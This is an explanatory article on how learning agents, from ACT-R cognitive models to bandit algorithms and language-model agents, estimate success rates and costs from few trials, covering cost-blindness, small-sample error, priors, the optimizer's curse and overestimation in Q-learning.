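# How learning agents choose actions from few trials: errors in estimated success and neglect of cost

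## What must an agent know to choose between actions?

Learning by trial and error means acting, seeing what happens, and doing more of what worked. Psychologists studied it in people and animals long before computer scientists began studying it seriously around 1980, under the name reinforcement learning. It is now one of the main ways companies train language models. Much of the theory concerns what an agent achieves after thousands or millions of attempts, but in practice the agent has often made only five. It then needs to know how far to trust a success rate based on so few attempts, and whether a success was worth the time, money or computation it took.

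*Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), defines an agent as a system that performs actions, observes their effects and uses the feedback to adapt its policy. The policy is the rule, fixed or learned, that the agent uses to pick an action in a given situation. It can be as simple as a lookup table or as large as a neural network, and it may involve randomness.

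A trial is one attempt at an action or task whose outcome the agent observes. The environment, meaning everything outside the agent, then returns a reward, which is a number that measures how good the result was. For many tasks the reward is either 1 or 0, as when a program passes or fails its tests. If an attempt takes forty steps and the only reward arrives at the end, the agent has sparse outcome feedback, which covers the whole attempt but gives no information about individual steps. The agent then faces the problem of credit assignment, which is to decide which earlier steps deserve credit or blame for the outcome. For example, a coding agent that rewrote three functions and failed the last test knows that something went wrong but not which function to blame, and it may well have written two of them correctly.

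It is easier to start with single actions that succeed or fail at once.

### Success, value and cost

To compare two such actions, an agent needs the success probability P of each, which is the true chance that the action leads to the goal. It also needs the value G of the goal and the expected cost C of each action. The utility of an action is then

U = PG − C

and the agent should take the action with the highest U. The formula comes from ACT-R, a computer model of human thinking. The agent pays C whether or not the action succeeds, since a failed attempt takes time too. G and C have to be in the same unit, or the subtraction means nothing. In ACT-R the unit is time: Rudin and Duek (2015), in *Subsymbolic Performance of ACT-R*, describe G as the time the system is willing to spend on the goal and C as the time it expects to need. Dollars would do as well. Belavkin (2005) sets the rule beside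 the classical theory of expected utility, in which a decision maker multiplies the value of each possible result by its probability and adds up the products. If failure is worth nothing, that sum is just PG.

Suppose the goal value G is 20, as in Belavkin's illustration. Action A succeeds nine times in ten and costs 8. Action B succeeds seven times in ten and costs 2. The utility of A is 0.9 × 20 − 8 = 10, and that of B is 0.7 × 20 − 2 = 12, so B is the better choice even though it fails three times as often. An agent that ignores cost compares 18 with 14 and picks A, whose utility is 2 units lower. This error is called cost-blindness, which means choosing as if the time, money or computation an action uses were free.

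Ignoring cost does no harm in this example if the goal is valuable enough. A's higher success rate is worth 0.2G and A costs 6 more, so A is the right choice once G exceeds 30. Rudin and Duek describe this effect as a trade-off between speed and accuracy, in which success probability matters more as the goal becomes more valuable. Ignoring cost is more of a problem when the goal's value is low. At G = 20, an action with P = 0.3 and C = 8 has a utility of −2, so the agent should not take it. ACT-R gives up on a goal when no available action has a utility above zero. An agent that ignores cost would not give up while any available action had some chance of success, because PG would be above zero for that action.

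P and C must also cover what happens after the action. Suppose the agent can turn to A when B fails, and B's failure doesn't change A's chances. Starting with B then gives a success probability of 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.97 at an expected cost of 2 + 0.3 × 8 = 4.4, for a utility of 15. Starting with A and turning to B if A fails gives the same probability at an expected cost of 8.2, for a utility of 11.2. An agent that will keep trying until something works is therefore choosing which action to try first.

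Vatsa and Eiers (2026), in *Bellman Language Models*, give an example from customer support in which a customer can't send picture messages. In eight past cases, roaming was off in six, airplane mode was on in four, and the phone was limited to 2G in four. Checking roaming or airplane mode takes one customer turn each, and checking the network takes two. Dividing each problem's probability by the turns needed to check for it gives 0.75 for roaming, 0.5 for airplane mode and 0.25 for the network. Checking in that order would have taken 21 turns over the eight cases, against 22 to 30 for the other five orders. The advantage is small, and Vatsa and Eiers add that order matters even less in the full telecom workflow, where success comes from making every check, in almost any order.

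### When the agent has to find out P for itself

The agent has to estimate a value such as P = 0.7 from its trials, and a short run of trials can easily mislead it. Suppose it knows A's figures from long experience, knows that B costs 2, and has tried B five times. It estimates P as the share of those five trials that succeeded. The agent will rate B above A, whose utility is 10, only if this estimate is above 0.6.

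| Successes of B in five trials | Chance of this result | Estimated P | Estimated utility of B | Which looks better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 0 | −2 | A |
| 1 | 2.8% | 0.2 | 2 | A |
| 2 | 13.2% | 0.4 | 6 | A |
| 3 | 30.9% | 0.6 | 10 | neither |
| 4 | 36.0% | 0.8 | 14 | B |
| 5 | 16.8% | 1.0 | 18 | B |

In about 16% of samples, B succeeds at most twice, which makes A look better. If B succeeds three times, the two actions look equally good. B looks better in only 53% of samples, even though it is the better action and this agent weighs cost correctly.

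The standard model of this choice is the multi-armed bandit, in which an agent chooses repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) traces the name to a gambler facing several slot machines, or one-armed bandits, that look identical but pay differently. In the basic version, the agent picks one of K actions, or arms, in each of T rounds. It receives a random reward whose distribution depends only on the arm and never changes, and it sees only the reward of the arm it picked. For example, a news site that picks a headline for each visitor gets a reward of 1 for a click and 0 otherwise, but never learns whether the visitor would have clicked on a different headline. An investor choosing a stock has more information, because the day's prices show what every other stock would have earned. The original application was drug trials, in which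 researchers wanted to collect useful data while harming patients as little as possible.

An agent sees only the results of the actions it picks, so its choices affect what evidence it gets. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) contrasts this with passive learning, in which the data are there from the start and the learner only has to generalize. In a bandit, earning reward competes with collecting informative data. Exploitation means taking the action that looks best, and exploration means taking a different one to learn about it. The McGill University lecture *Multi-arm Bandits* points out that a bandit has only one step and the reward follows immediately, so the agent does not face the problem of credit assignment, which is working out which earlier steps led to a reward.

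A bandit algorithm maximizes a single number, the reward, so it accounts for cost only if the designer includes cost in that number. For A and B, the reward could be 20 minus the cost after a success and 0 minus the cost after a failure. The reward would then be 12 or −8 for A and 18 or −2 for B, with averages of 10 for A and 12 for B. If the designer instead records 1 for success and 0 for failure, the averages become 0.9 and 0.7, and a better algorithm will settle on A more reliably. Both kinds of reward are in use. *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions Between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (Chen, Lv and Xie, 2026) lists binary clicks and cost-sensitive rewards among the forms feedback can take. In Slivkins's examples, a web designer counts clicks, while a data center engineer measures how long jobs take to finish.

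### From estimates to a choice

An agent also needs a rule for choosing an action from its estimates. A greedy agent always takes the action with the highest current estimate, which *Multi-Armed Bandits* (Albrecht and Herrmann, 2024) defines as the greedy action. After B succeeds in two of five trials, a greedy agent estimates B at 6 and takes A, so it learns nothing more about B.

Softmax leaves some room for the other action. It picks at random, with a probability that rises exponentially in estimated utility:

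Pr(i) = e^(Uᵢ/t) / Σⱼ e^(Uⱼ/t)

Here Pr(i) is the probability of choosing action i, the sum runs over all available actions, and t is the temperature, which sets how random the choice is. With two actions, the probabilities at a given temperature depend only on the difference between the utilities. If the agent has the true utilities, 10 and 12, it chooses B with probability 1/(1 + e^(−2/t)), which is 98% at a temperature of 0.5, 88% at 1 and 62% at 4. As t approaches zero, softmax turns into greedy choice, and at very high temperatures the agent chooses each action about half the time. The effect of a given temperature depends on the unit of utility, so an agent that counts in cents needs a temperature a hundred times higher than one that counts in dollars to behave the same way.

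Softmax's randomness gives a neglected action some chance of another trial, but the formula doesn't account for how many trials each estimate is based on. It also can't correct for a cost that the agent leaves out. If an agent ignores cost and values A at 18 and the other action at 14, softmax at temperature 1 picks A 98% of the time.

### Agents built on language models

A language model is a neural network that has learned from large amounts of text to predict what comes next, so it can write text and code. It becomes a language-model agent when it is run inside a program that builds its prompts, runs its tools and keeps track of what has happened so far. Van Duijn and colleagues call this program the harness. *Self-Challenging Language Model Agents* (2025) describes a loop in which the model produces an action, which may be a question to the user or code that calls a tool. The response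 is then added to the context, the text that the model reads before its next action. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the policy as turning the history of observations, actions and rewards into a probability for each possible next action.

What such an agent does therefore depends on the model's weights (the numbers inside the network) and on the history it reads. It can learn from trials through either one. In training, developers sample complete attempts at a task (rollouts), score each one, and adjust the weights so that the model becomes more likely to repeat what succeeded. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), an automatic check supplies the score, usually pass or fail. Training changes how likely the model is to choose each action, but it need not produce an explicit estimate of P for each action.

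The other route leaves the weights unchanged. The harness puts a record of past attempts into the context, for example that B worked twice in five tries at two minutes each, and the model reads it before choosing. This is a form of in-context learning. Van Duijn and colleagues consider it easy to use but limited, since the model itself retains nothing. Long records also require a lot of computation, because the work of processing a text grows with the square of its length, so consulting past experience has its own C. Changing the weights makes the learning last, but they consider it too slow for most applications in which a user is waiting.

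A good estimate does not guarantee a good decision. Vatsa and Eiers built a simulated coding task in which they knew the true probabilities, asked a language model to estimate them, and computed the best decisions from its estimates. Those decisions were as good as those computed from the true probabilities, but the model did worse when it chose for itself. This suggests that the model's weakness in this task was in choosing rather than estimating, though one simulated task can't show how language models behave in general.

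### Two different errors

In the example, misestimating P and leaving out C can each lead the agent to choose A and lose 2 units, but the two errors need different remedies. The error in P comes from chance in a short record, and it shrinks with more trials of B. More trials don't fix a missing C. After a million attempts with only pass or fail as feedback, an agent that ignores cost would know almost exactly that A succeeds at a rate of 0.9 and B at 0.7, and it would still pick A. An agent can also include C but get its value wrong. If it puts A's cost at 5 instead of 8, it gives A a utility of 13 and prefers it to B. To correct this, it would need a record of how long A took, not only whether A worked.

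An agent's choice alone doesn't reveal which error it made, and the errors can cancel. A cost-blind agent that has seen B succeed in all five trials compares 18 for A with 20 for B and chooses B. B is the right action, but the agent chooses it only because it overestimates B's chance of success by enough to make up for the cost it ignores. This would happen in about 17% of samples. To tell the errors apart, an experimenter has to change one quantity at a time. Suppose a greedy agent has seen B succeed in two of five trials and prefers A. Doubling A's cost to 16 lowers A's utility to 2, below the 6 that the agent estimates for B. If the agent weighs cost, it will switch to B without any new trials, but if it is cost-blind, it will keep choosing A.

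## How does an agent learn success rates and costs from its own record?

ACT-R, the computer model of human thinking that uses the rule U = PG − C, also has equations for learning P and C from experience. It represents skills as if-then rules, such as "if the goal is to make a choice, then press button 1". At each step, ACT-R finds every rule whose "if" part fits the situation, estimates the utility of each, and applies the rule with the highest estimate. Selecting and applying a rule takes 50 milliseconds of simulated time. Researchers test ACT-R by running it on the same task as people and comparing the results.

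### Counting successes, failures and seconds

Early versions of ACT-R keep three totals for each rule: its successes, its failures and its efforts. Efforts are the seconds that passed between applying the rule and reaching the goal or failing, added up over all past uses. The estimates are then

P = successes / (successes + failures)

C = efforts / (successes + failures)

C is therefore the average time per use, and G has a default of 20 seconds.

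Fu and Anderson (2004) work through one update in *Extending the Computational Abilities of the Procedural Learning Mechanism in ACT-R*. A rule starts with one success, one failure and 0.5 seconds of effort, so P is 0.5, C is 0.25 and the utility is 9.75. When the rule then leads to a success after 0.1 seconds, P rises to 0.67, C falls to 0.2 and the utility rises to 13.13. If the rule had failed after the same 0.1 seconds, its utility would have been 6.47. A single trial has this much effect because the record is short. After 100 uses, half of them successful, one more success would add only about 0.1 to the utility. The researcher who builds the model chooses the starting totals, which work like imaginary trials.

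Because P and C also cover later steps, ACT-R can calculate what an intermediate step is worth. The ACT-R textbook pages that Rudin and Duek reproduce give the example of a student who has to expand a bracket before solving an equation. The whole problem is worth 18 seconds. If the expansion works, the student has a two-thirds chance of solving the rest, which will take another 3 seconds, so expanding the bracket is worth 2/3 × 18 − 3 = 9 seconds. ACT-R therefore spends less time on a goal, and abandons it sooner, when several uncertain steps must follow it.

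ACT-R adds random noise to each utility before comparing them, which has almost the same effect as choosing by softmax. With enough noise, a rule that failed early can still get another trial, which a greedy agent would rarely give it. Suppose rules X and Y both start at 9.75, and X is better, with a true P of 0.8 against 0.5 for Y. ACT-R tries X first, and X fails, which lowers its utility to 6.47. ACT-R then tries Y, which succeeds, and Y's utility rises to 13.13. In the long run Y's utility will settle near 10, still well above 6.47, so without noise ACT-R would return to X only after a very bad run for Y, such as four failures in a row right after that success. Gray, Schoelles and Sims describe the same danger in *Learning to Choose the Most Effective Strategy* (2004). They explain that the model settles on whatever does well early if there is too little noise, and never settles if there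 is too much.

A model with a fixed amount of noise has trouble matching behavior both early and late in learning. Belavkin and Ritter (2004), in *OPTIMIST*, modeled mice that were learning which of two doors led out of a box. Their ACT-R model matched the mice for the first five days and then made more errors than the mice. Less noise would have corrected the fit for the later days but worsened it for the early ones.

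The rule does predict how people respond to a more valuable goal. In a 1963 experiment by Myers and colleagues, which Fu and Anderson reanalyzed, people guessed repeatedly which of two options was correct. When one option was correct 80% of the time, people chose it in 87% of trials if they were unpaid and in 95% if they were paid ten cents per correct answer. ACT-R reproduces this increase with a higher G, which gives differences in P more weight relative to the noise. But both options took the same effort, so the experiment tests P and G but not C.

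### Copying blocks when looking takes time

Gray, Schoelles and Sims varied how long people had to wait to see a pattern they were copying, in a task called Blocks World. A person copies a pattern of eight colored blocks from a target window on a computer screen into a workspace window, taking the blocks from a third window. Gray covers hide all three windows, and only one can be open at a time. The workspace and the supply of blocks open as soon as the cursor enters them. The target window opens after a delay, or lockout, of 0, 400 or 3,200 milliseconds, depending on the group. Each group had 18 people, who did 48 trials each, and a trial ended only when the copy was correct.

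People could look at the target again for every block, or memorize several blocks at a time. Looking more often means waiting through more lockouts, while memorizing more blocks takes longer and risks forgetting. The researchers counted the blocks each person placed correctly between the first and second looks in trials 25 to 48, when people had settled into a strategy. The longer the lockout, the more blocks people placed. With a lockout of 3,200 milliseconds, they placed about 4.2 on average, 1.84 more than with no lockout.

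*The Soft Constraints Hypothesis* (Gray, Sims and colleagues, 2006) reports results for all six lockouts in this experiment over a longer stretch, trials 11 to 48. The average rose with each longer lockout, from 2.00 blocks with no lockout to 3.58 at 3,200 milliseconds. People also looked at the target less often (2.9 times per trial, down from 5.6), and their first look lasted longer (4.6 seconds, up from 1.6).

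Gray, Schoelles and Sims gave the ACT-R model eight strategies, for memorizing from one to eight blocks per look. After each look, the model placed blocks until it could recall no more, then chose a strategy for the next round. They updated each strategy's totals after its own round rather than at the end of the trial. Every trial ended in a correct copy, so an update at the end would have recorded a success every time a rule was applied. In one trial that they sampled, ACT-R applied rules 762 times over 128 simulated seconds, and all 762 would have counted as successes.

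The model almost always placed at least one block in a round, and ACT-R counted that as a success. P therefore stayed at 1 for all eight strategies, and the model could choose between them only by cost. A round with one block is the quickest, and by trial 25 the model was memorizing one block per look at every lockout.

The model went wrong because it compared strategies by the cost of a single round. With no lockout, it learned a utility of 8.4 for the one-block strategy and 1.9 for the four-block strategy. With G at 20 and P at 1, their rounds therefore cost about 11.6 and 18.1 seconds. Even if the four-block strategy placed only two blocks per round, it would take about 9 seconds per block, compared with 11.6 for the one-block strategy, so it was probably the faster way to copy the pattern. A longer lockout didn't change the model's preference, because it added the same delay to one round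 of any strategy. The model's costs did not reflect that someone who looks eight times waits through four times as many lockouts as someone who looks twice. Noise rarely changed the choice, because with no lockout the two-block strategy's utility was 3.6 seconds lower than the one-block strategy's, and at this model's noise level it would be chosen less than once in a thousand times.

### Counting part of a task as a success

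The researchers first considered making the goal worth more when a strategy placed more blocks. But ACT-R applies one goal value, G, to all competing rules, so this would have required larger changes to the program. Instead, they tried three alternative ways for the model to count successes and failures.

Success-Weighted counting adds one success for every block placed, so the cost C becomes the time per block. It ignores blocks that the model memorized and then forgot, so the success rate P stays at 1. This model placed more blocks than people did, and almost the same number at every lockout. The strategies for four to eight blocks had nearly equal utilities, so noise largely determined which one the model chose.

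All-Weighted counting also records a failure for each forgotten block. If the model memorizes eight blocks and places three, it records three successes and five failures, which lowers P. But the failures also count in the denominator of C, so failing early lowers C. Suppose that memorizing six blocks takes 6 seconds and placing each one takes 3. If the model places all six, the round lasts 24 seconds, or 4 seconds per memorized block. If it places one and forgets the rest, the round lasts 9 seconds, or 1.5 seconds per memorized block. The failed round still counts against the strategy overall in this example, because P for that round is only 1/6, but the lower C offsets part of the penalty.

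Mixed-Weighted counting includes the forgotten blocks in P but not in C. The failed round then counts as 9 seconds per placed block, compared with 4 for the complete round. In the table, the error is the root-mean-square difference, in blocks, between the model and people.

| Way of counting | P | C | Error | Extra blocks placed at 3,200 ms compared with 0 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | share of rounds that place any block | time per round | 2.26 | none |
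| Success-Weighted | always 1 | time per placed block | 1.42 | 0.09 |
| All-Weighted | share of memorized blocks placed | time per memorized block | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Mixed-Weighted | share of memorized blocks placed | time per placed block | 0.44 | 0.79 |
| People | | | | 1.84 |

Mixed-Weighted counting fits best, but it produces less than half of the change people showed. The difference between 0.60 and 0.44 is also weak evidence, since it is based on the averages of three groups and the researchers devised the alternatives after seeing the default fail. The default's failure is more certain, because it follows from the arithmetic. Gray and colleagues suspect that part of the remaining gap arises because the model forgets too little over the task's long delays.

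### When to give up

An agent also has to judge the cost of an action that has never succeeded. *Conflict Resolution by Random Estimated Costs* (Belavkin, 2003) gives the example of turning the sides of a Rubik's cube at random. This may eventually solve the puzzle, but the agent needs to know how long to continue before trying something else.

Belavkin assumes that an agent that keeps using one strategy reaches the goal at random moments, at a constant average rate. Statisticians call this a Poisson process. Suppose the agent has spent t seconds and had n successes. If it considered all rates equally likely at the start, Bayes' rule gives an average estimate of (n + 1)/t successes per second. The estimated time per success is then roughly

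t / (n + 1)

The simpler estimate t/n is undefined when n is zero, whereas this one can be used from the first failure. It is slightly optimistic, as if the agent had already had one success.

The agent uses its current estimate as the time limit for the next attempt. Suppose an action takes 10 seconds and the agent starts with a limit of 1 second. The attempt fails, the estimate is 1, and the agent tries for another second. It has now spent 2 seconds, so the next limit is 2, and after further failures the limits are 4, 8 and 16. The attempt with a limit of 16 succeeds after 10 seconds, bringing the total to 26 seconds for one success. The new estimate is 26/2 = 13, and more successes bring it down toward 10. If another action has a lower estimate after any of these attempts, the agent switches to it.

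Belavkin has the agent stop when it reaches its estimated time, because the chance of exactly one success is highest at the expected time. He treats this as the point of greatest uncertainty and so the best time to make a new estimate. An agent that stops there will cut off 37% of attempts even when its estimate is exactly right. The argument also doesn't show that stopping is worthwhile in itself. If the success rate were constant and known, a long wait without success wouldn't change the chance of success in the next minute, so the agent would have no more reason to stop than before. An agent that doesn't know the rate has a reason to stop, because each failure raises its estimate of the cost and can make another action look better.

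Belavkin and Ritter put this estimate into ACT-R in place of PG − C. The program draws a random number for each rule, between zero and twice the rule's estimated time per success, then applies the rule with the lowest number. A rule's noise therefore shrinks as its estimate falls, which addresses the problem that the mice learned faster than the model. On one set of mouse data, the share of variation the model explained rose from 85% to 93%. Belavkin and Ritter call these results early and ask for tests on other tasks.

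Time per success equals C/P. In the earlier example, it is 8/0.9 = 8.9 for action A and 2/0.7 = 2.9 for action B, so B is the better choice for an agent that can keep trying. However, this comparison leaves out G, so, as Belavkin and Ritter point out, the method can't distinguish a $10 prize from a $100 prize that takes the same time to win. They had to add separate rewards and penalties that change the recorded costs.

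### Replacing P and C with one number

Fu and Anderson objected that the early rules require someone to sort every outcome into success or failure beforehand. A doctor who compares treatments sees some patients improve a lot and others a little, and a yes-or-no record discards that information. They proposed updating the utility directly, by the difference between the reward that the agent expected and the one it got. Later versions of ACT-R do this. The course notes *Introduction to ACT R* give the rule as

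U ← U + a(R − d − U)

Here R is the reward, d is the time since ACT-R selected the rule, and a is the learning rate. *Utility Learning* (2020), a set of notes on the ACT-R tutorial, gives a default learning rate of 0.2. At that rate, each reward moves U one fifth of the way toward R − d.

Action B has a reward of 20 for success, a reward of 0 for failure, and a time cost of 2. If U starts at 0, one success raises it to 3.6 and a second raises it to 6.48. A failure then lowers it to 4.78. Over many trials U will average 12, which equals PG − C for B. This works only if a failure delivers a reward of 0, because ACT-R updates U only when a reward arrives. A failure that delivers no reward leaves U unchanged at that moment.

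The new equation can learn from rewards of any size, so placing three blocks can earn a larger reward than placing one. It also adapts faster when conditions change. Under the old equations, one more trial hardly changes the estimate for a rule that already has 100 trials, whereas the new equation always gives the latest reward a weight of one fifth. But however long the agent practices, U remains about as noisy as an average over nine trials.

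The agent also can't adjust right away when the value of the goal changes. If G doubles from 20 to 40 for actions A and B, an agent with separate estimates of P and C can calculate new utilities of 28 for A and 26 for B, and switch to A at once. An agent that has stored only the old utilities, 10 and 12, has to learn both again from new trials. It also can't tell whether A's lower utility comes from failing too often or from taking too long.

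### How the definition of success sets the weight of cost

The later rule would not by itself have fixed the Blocks World model. If every round that placed a block earned a reward of 20, U would settle near 20 minus the length of the round, and the model would again choose the one-block strategy. When an agent compares two actions by PG − C, it weighs G times the difference in P against the difference in C. If success is so easy that every action has a P of 1, the actions differ only in cost. Cost also decides the choice when success is too hard. If only rounds that placed all eight blocks counted as successes, almost every round would fail, and the model would choose the strategy that fails fastest. If the record contains no costs, the agent chooses by success alone, which is how language models rewarded only for correct answers can learn to overuse tools.

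Gray, Sims and colleagues measured time to the end of the whole trial, so they did not have to define partial success. Their 2006 model uses Q-learning, an algorithm that learns a value for each action in each situation. The situation is the number of blocks still to place, and the action is the number to memorize next, which gives 36 possible combinations. After each round, the model receives a penalty equal to the time the round took, and from these penalties it learns how long the rest of the trial will take after each choice. A forgotten block leads to another round, which takes time, so failures do not have to be counted separately.

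With no lockout, memorizing two blocks on the first look gave the shortest expected trial, at 26.4 seconds. With a 3,200-millisecond lockout, memorizing eight gave 37.6 seconds and memorizing one gave 39.7. When the researchers turned these values into choices with softmax, the number of blocks placed differed from people's by a root-mean-square error of only 0.092. This error is not directly comparable with the earlier 0.44, because they fitted four settings of the new model to these data. The model also practiced for 100,000 trials at each lockout, while people needed about ten. Even so, a model that considers only time can reproduce what people did, as long as it counts the time for the whole task.

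People can also save time on one step in a way that slows the whole task. Gray, Sims and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people programmed a simulated video recorder. Some could look up the program details at any time with a glance or a click, while others had to memorize them first. Those who could look up the details often relied on imperfect memory instead, and they made more errors and needed more attempts than those who had memorized them.

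*When, What, and How Much to Reward in Reinforcement Learning-Based Models* (Janssen and Gray, 2012) examined these choices in a task with 36 combinations of situation and action. The study varied whether the reward came after each part of the task or at the end, whether it measured speed or accuracy, and how finely it was graded. All three changed what the model learned, and timing had the largest effect.

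## How wrong is a success rate estimated from a few trials?

As an estimate of P, the share of past trials that succeeded is right on average if the trials are independent and the true P stays constant, but any one record can be far off. The usual measure of the typical error is the standard error,

SE = √(P(1 − P)/n)

where n is the number of trials. For action B in the earlier example, with P = 0.7 and five trials, the standard error is 0.20. With G at 20, that makes the utility wrong by about 4, which is twice the true difference between A and B. Halving the standard error takes four times as many trials. For B's true value of 0.7 to lie two standard errors above 0.6, the point where B ties with A, the agent needs a standard error of 0.05, which takes 84 trials.

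The agent doesn't know P, so it has to put its estimate into the formula. After three successes in three trials, the estimate is 1 and the formula gives a standard error of zero, even though P could be lower. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated 80,000 tests of 3 to 100 questions with known success rates. Even with 100 questions, the usual 95% interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time.

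### Failures in a row and wrong rankings

An action with success probability P fails n times in a row with probability (1 − P)^n. For P = 0.05 and 20 trials, this is 36%. An agent that sees no successes estimates P as zero, so it estimates the action's utility as −C, however valuable the goal is. Suppose the goal is worth 1,000 and each attempt costs 8. The action's true utility is 42, but the agent estimates it as −8 and gives up. It would take 59 trials to bring the chance of seeing no successes below 5%.

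Comparing two actions is harder than judging one, because both estimates vary. Suppose two actions cost the same and have true success rates of 0.6 and 0.4.

| Trials of each action | Worse action looks better | Tie | Better action looks better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16.6% | 20.1% | 63.3% |
| 10 | 12.8% | 11.7% | 75.5% |
| 20 | 7.4% | 5.5% | 87.1% |
| 50 | 1.7% | 1.0% | 97.3% |

If two actions have success rates of 0.6 and 0.4, an agent that tries each five times and chooses the one with more successes, breaking ties at random, picks the worse action 27% of the time. If the rates were 0.55 and 0.45, it would need about four times as many trials to be equally reliable, because the number of trials required grows with the inverse square of the difference between the rates.

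### Starting from a prior

An agent can avoid estimates of 0 and 1 by starting with a prior, which is a probability distribution over the values that P might have. For success rates, the usual choice is a Beta distribution. It has two settings, a and b, which work like imaginary successes and failures, much as ACT-R's starting totals do. After s successes in n real trials, the average estimate is

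(s + a) / (n + a + b)

Setting a and b to 1 treats every value of P as equally likely at the start and gives the estimate (s + 1)/(n + 2), known as Laplace's rule. The estimate is 0.2 after 0 successes in 3 trials and 0.8 after 3 successes. In the second case, the updated distribution gives P a 95% chance of lying between 0.40 and 0.99. Bowyer and colleagues recommend this kind of interval for short tests.

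A prior can also change which action looks best when the actions have been tried different numbers of times. An action that succeeded in its only trial has a higher raw success rate than one that succeeded in nine of ten trials. Under Laplace's rule, their estimated success rates are 0.67 and 0.83, so the second action looks better.

With three trials, Laplace's rule is more accurate than the raw share only when P is between about 0.12 and 0.88. At P = 0.5, its root-mean-square error is 0.17, compared with 0.29 for the raw share. At P = 0.05, its error is 0.20, compared with 0.13. Suppose an action never works, has a cost of 2 and serves a goal worth 20. Under Laplace's rule, its estimated utility stays above zero until it has failed eight times. If most of the available actions are useless, the agent incurs the cost of eight failures on each of them.

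A confident prior causes larger errors. An agent that starts with 18 imaginary successes and 2 imaginary failures first estimates P at 0.9. If the true P is 0.3 and the agent succeeds in 3 of its first 10 trials, it still estimates 0.7. After 100 trials with 30 successes, the estimate is 0.4.

### Why the best-looking action disappoints

Suppose ten actions all have a true success rate of 0.5 and the agent tries each of them ten times. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the ten averages 0.74. This is selection bias, because an agent that picks the action with the highest estimate is picking the one that happened to succeed most often by luck.

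The overestimate matters when the agent compares the winner with an action it knows better. If it must take one of the ten, the overestimate doesn't affect how well it does, since they are all equally good. Suppose each of the ten costs 2 and so has a true utility of 8, and the agent already knows that A has a utility of 10. It will abandon A if any new action succeeds at least seven times in ten. The chance of this is 17% with one new action and 85% with ten. Testing a larger number of inferior actions therefore makes the agent more likely to abandon a good one. It may discover this mistake as it keeps using the new action, but it may never retry an action that it underestimates.

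Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, named this effect in decision analysis, where consultants estimate the value of several options and recommend the one with the highest estimate. They showed that the decision maker should expect to be disappointed even if every estimate is unbiased. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, reproduces their figures for options of equal value with independent, normally distributed errors. On average, the highest estimate is too high by 0.56 standard errors with two options, 0.85 with three and 1.54 with ten. For the ten actions above, the standard error is 0.158, so the highest estimate is too high by 0.24 on average, and its expected value is again 0.74.

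Ben-Haim also gives a short proof that the winner's error, its estimate minus its true value, can't be negative on average. The winner's estimate is at least as high as the truly best option's estimate, and its true value is no higher than that option's. The winner's error is therefore at least as high as the best option's error, which averages zero.

The bias shrinks as the options move apart, because luck is then less likely to decide which one looks best. With three options one standard error apart, the average overestimate is 0.54 standard errors and the agent picks the best option 73% of the time. At two standard errors apart, the figures are 0.21 and 92%. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives these overestimates, replacing earlier values of 0.22 and 0.05 that came from a simulation error. The bias also shrinks when the estimates share an error. If a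 company compares several ways to develop an oil field and has overestimated the amount of oil, all the values are too high together, so the shared error doesn't favor any one of them.

Smith and Winkler propose correcting the estimates with a prior. If the prior matches how true values vary among the options, the winner's adjusted estimate is right on average. Laplace's rule would lower the average winning estimate for the ten actions only from 0.74 to 0.70, because it assumes success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, when all ten are actually 0.5. Ben-Haim objects that the agent may have no good source for such a prior. The other actions' results can supply part of it. If ten estimates differ no more than they would by chance, the true rates are probably close together, and the agent should move the winner's estimate most of the way toward the average of all ten.

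### Overestimates that build up over several steps

Thirteen years before Smith and Winkler's article, Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, had found the same bias in Q-learning, the algorithm that later reproduced people's choices in Blocks World. Q-learning updates the value of an action toward

r + γ max Q

Here r is the immediate reward, max Q is the highest estimated value among the actions available next, and γ is the discount factor, a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Every update therefore uses the highest of several uncertain estimates.

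Thrun and Schwartz were interested in errors that arise when a neural network, rather than an exact table, stores the values. They assumed errors spread evenly between −ε and ε, with an average of zero. If n actions are equally good, each update then overestimates the value by an average of

γε(n − 1)/(n + 1)

With five actions, the average overestimate is two thirds of γε. The algorithm stores the inflated value and uses it to update the value of the previous step. For an unfavorable task with 60 steps, five actions at each step and a reward of 1 at the end, learning is predicted to fail once ε exceeds about 0.009. In a simulation, a robot learned to drive around an obstacle to a goal that also gave a reward of 1. One type of network often learned values that were too high by 10 or more, although no sequence of actions could yield more than 1.

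Such errors can shrink slowly with experience, even when the agent stores a separate value for each action. In *Double Q-learning*, van Hasselt (2010) simulated roulette with 170 one-dollar bets and the option to walk away, which is worth nothing. Almost every bet loses 5.3 cents on average. After 100,000 rounds of updating every action, Q-learning valued each bet at $22.63 to $22.67. With a different learning-rate schedule, it still valued them at about $9.60. Every bet leads back to the same roulette table, so the overestimate of the best bet enters the value of all the others. With van Hasselt's discount factor of 0.95, an overestimate of one dollar per step can build up to $20.

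### Choosing with one sample and evaluating with another

Van Hasselt's remedy is to split the trials in half. The agent uses one half to choose an action and the other to estimate its value. Luck in the first half can still determine which action the agent chooses, but it doesn't affect the estimate from the second half. For the ten equal actions, that estimate averages 0.5, the true success rate.

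A different bias appears when the actions are not equally good. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a comparison of corrections for randomized experiments, defines the winner's curse in two ways, as the gap between the estimate and the true value of the chosen treatment, or as the gap between the estimate and the true value of the best treatment. Splitting the sample gives an unbiased estimate of the chosen action's value, but this estimate is on average lower than the best action's value whenever the agent might choose wrongly.

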